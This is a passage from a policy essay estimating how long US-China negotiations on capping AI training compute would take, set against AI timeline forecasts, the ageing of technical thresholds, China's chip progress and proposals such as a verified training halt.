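The evidence from the United States is mixed. The Los Angeles Times reports that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models are asking for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor in May that he supported talks with China to reach "some kind of international agreement." Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to discuss how to moderate the pace of AI development,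 but warned that nobody should expect a treaty.

But President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain. The AI bills closest to passing in Congress restrict what China can buy but not American training runs. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, so this may change a little in January. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. But Democratic politicians have so far shown more interest in tightening chip controls on China than in limits on both countries.

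Chinese leaders talk about the risk more readily than Trump does, as Xi did in Shenzhen. A column carried by Jewish World Review in September reports that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. It concludes that Chinese officials already believe the risks are serious, but need convincing that AI safety is not just a way to hold China back.

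On this evidence, a risk awareness moment has arrived, or nearly arrived, among the American public but not among the officials who would have to negotiate. Neither government has proposed limiting its own training or put compute on the agenda. Guest's definition is hard to apply, though, because it requires only that extreme measures have become possible, and nobody can know that until somebody tries one. Historians might well still date the moment to 2026.

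The present talks would not pass Guest's test of serious negotiations either. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explicitly recommends a dialogue rather than a negotiation, with the two sides comparing how they assess and handle particular dangers. That may be the right place to start, but it means Guest's four years have probably not begun.

### If serious talks opened in January 2027

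Suppose, optimistically, that negotiations began next month, after the two presidents agreed in Miami to negotiate a cap on training. The table counts from January 2027 and adds Guest's six months for members to start following the terms.

| Time to signature | Basis | Signed | Mostly followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Bristol author's lower guess | January 2028 | July 2028 |
| 2 years | Low end of Guest's range | January 2029 | July 2029 |
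| 3.3 years | Guest's average without safeguards agreements | Spring 2030 | Autumn 2030 |
| 4 years | Guest's central estimate | January 2031 | July 2031 |
| 8 years | High end of Guest's range | January 2035 | July 2035 |

Guest's own dates would be a few months earlier, because he counted from the risk awareness moment. Negotiations that took more than two years would also run past the end of Trump's term.

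Forecasts of AI progress differ by more than twenty years, so the same negotiating schedule can look far too slow under one forecast and leave plenty of time under another. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the two governments act. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the same group, reports that the group's expected dates have since moved slightly earlier.

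The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, its panel forecast when most panellists would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047.

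The next table shows the chance, estimated with the lognormal formula, that an agreement is signed before each of these dates. The estimates assume that serious talks open in January 2027.

| Milestone | Date | Chance with a 4-year median | Chance with a 3.3-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's aim of an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Under 1% | About 1% |
| Kokotajlo's median for automated AI research | End of 2028 | 5% | 12% |
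| Superintelligence in *AI 2040* without a deal | During 2030 | 25–50% | 41–68% |
| Expert panel's 25 percent point | 2039 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Panel medians | 2047 and 2050 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

Dropping the safeguards agreements helps if the danger comes around 2030. It makes little difference if the danger comes in 2028, or after 2035.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. An AI that can do a machine-learning researcher's job would meet OpenAI's aim, whereas the panel is forecasting AI that outperforms lawyers, architects and everyone else who works mainly at a desk. The first milestone matters more for a compute agreement, because AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous systems long before it can do every other profession's work. So even if the panel is right, its dates are later than the deadline negotiators would face.

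The panel's forecast of near-term progress also looks too slow. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The evaluator METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. However, OpenAI's date is a company's target, and Kokotajlo's is one forecaster's median. A government that planned for an automated researcher around 2030 would be between these extremes, and on Guest's figures it would have roughly an even chance of signing an agreement in time.

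### Thresholds that age during the talks

Technical limits written into an early draft would be out of date by the time negotiators signed. The American chip controls show how quickly this can happen. The rules of October 2022 tested both a chip's computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes how BIS rewrote the test in October 2023 to look mainly at computing performance. The first test had lasted a year, and BIS could change it without anyone else's agreement. At Guest's pace, negotiators would go through four such cycles before they signed.

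Better software would also make limits on training outdated. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, and they expect better algorithms to cut the computation needed for a given result threefold each year. A training run that needed 10²⁴ operations when talks opened would therefore need only about 1.2 × 10²² four years later, because 3⁴ is 81. A few months after that, it would fall below the draft's approval threshold of 10². Guest expects the negotiation to take four years, by which time software progress would have used up nearly all of the hundredfold range that inspectors are supposed to watch.

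A formula for adjusting the number would avoid most of this, but the two sides would still have to agree on who measures algorithmic progress, much of which companies keep secret.

### China's own chips

The progress of China's chip industry also limits the time available for an agreement, but nobody can predict that progress well. Bessent thinks the industry is many years behind. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre sceptical of heavy regulation, points instead to the 7-nanometre processors that Chinese factories made for Huawei's phones despite the controls, and to DeepSeek's success with less computing power. China has ordered few H200s, which fits either view, because it may be confident in its own chips or its officials may want to protect domestic firms until they improve.

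The centre argues that the value of export controls depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it comes within two or three years, the controls could stop China from deploying it widely. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably have built its own chip supply, and the controls will have cost American companies sales and made China less dependent on Taiwan.

The same reasoning applies to an agreement. In January 2027 American and allied firms would still dominate the supply of AI chips, so the two governments could track most new chips by monitoring a handful of factories, including SMIC's in China. By 2035 they might have to inspect many more Chinese factories. American offers of chips or looser controls would also be worth less to Beijing by then, and Guest's suggestion that one worried government could pay the other to join would be harder to carry out.

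China's progress might also change who wants a deal. The AI Futures Project expects Beijing to accept one because China is behind, and a slowdown would be better for it than losing. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a treaty would be harder to get if the United States lost its lead. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, however, Dave Friedman argues that the plan attracts China with access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing, in turn, would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment. Even if the two governments share a fear of AI, they could still disagree about who should be ahead when the slowdown ends. Friedman's objection seems strong for the next few years, because American officials now describe their lead as the reason China is willing to talk.

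### Would a late agreement still help?

One argument that an agreement would come in time is that the danger from AI won't arrive all at once. If AI automates its own research in 2028, governments will still care how fast it improves afterwards, who else gets it and how many copies run, all of which depend on chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Epoch AI has traced only about 78 percent of the chips to their owners, but it had no legal powers. Alexander helped write the plan, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

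A late agreement might also be easier to reach, because governments that had seen what automated research could do, or had lived through a serious accident, would have more reason to sign. If the expert panel is right about the dates, even an eight-year negotiation would end with time to spare.

The opposing case is that limits on compute work only for a while. Alexander concedes that as chips and algorithms improve, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous systems on the equipment in an ordinary university laboratory. Neither side could then be sure that the other had no hidden project, so an agreement that depends on checking would be impossible. A cap on training would also do little about existing models that can do research themselves.

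Kokotajlo adds that a failed deal could leave the world worse off than it was before. Compute would keep accumulating during a slowdown, so if the deal broke down, the race would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute. He proposes that each country build its new data centres where the other could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that the owner would destroy them if the agreement collapsed. Neither legislature seems likely to pay for that. An agreement without this safeguard would have to last. Alexander notes that the START treaties held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

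To address the timing problem, the AI Futures Project proposes reversing the usual order. The two governments would first declare their chips and halt all new training, checking only that data centres are running finished models, and then negotiate lasting rules during the halt. Protection would begin with the halt, so four years of bargaining would matter less. Kokotajlo compares the work that would follow to the constant contact between American and Soviet staffs in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side settling details as they went.

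The halt would still need an agreement, and the side that was ahead would have to stop first and settle the terms later. The halt could also slow the later talks. In Fearon's model, governments settle sooner when having no deal harms them, and a halt would remove much of that harm, especially for a government that was happy to see its rival stand still.
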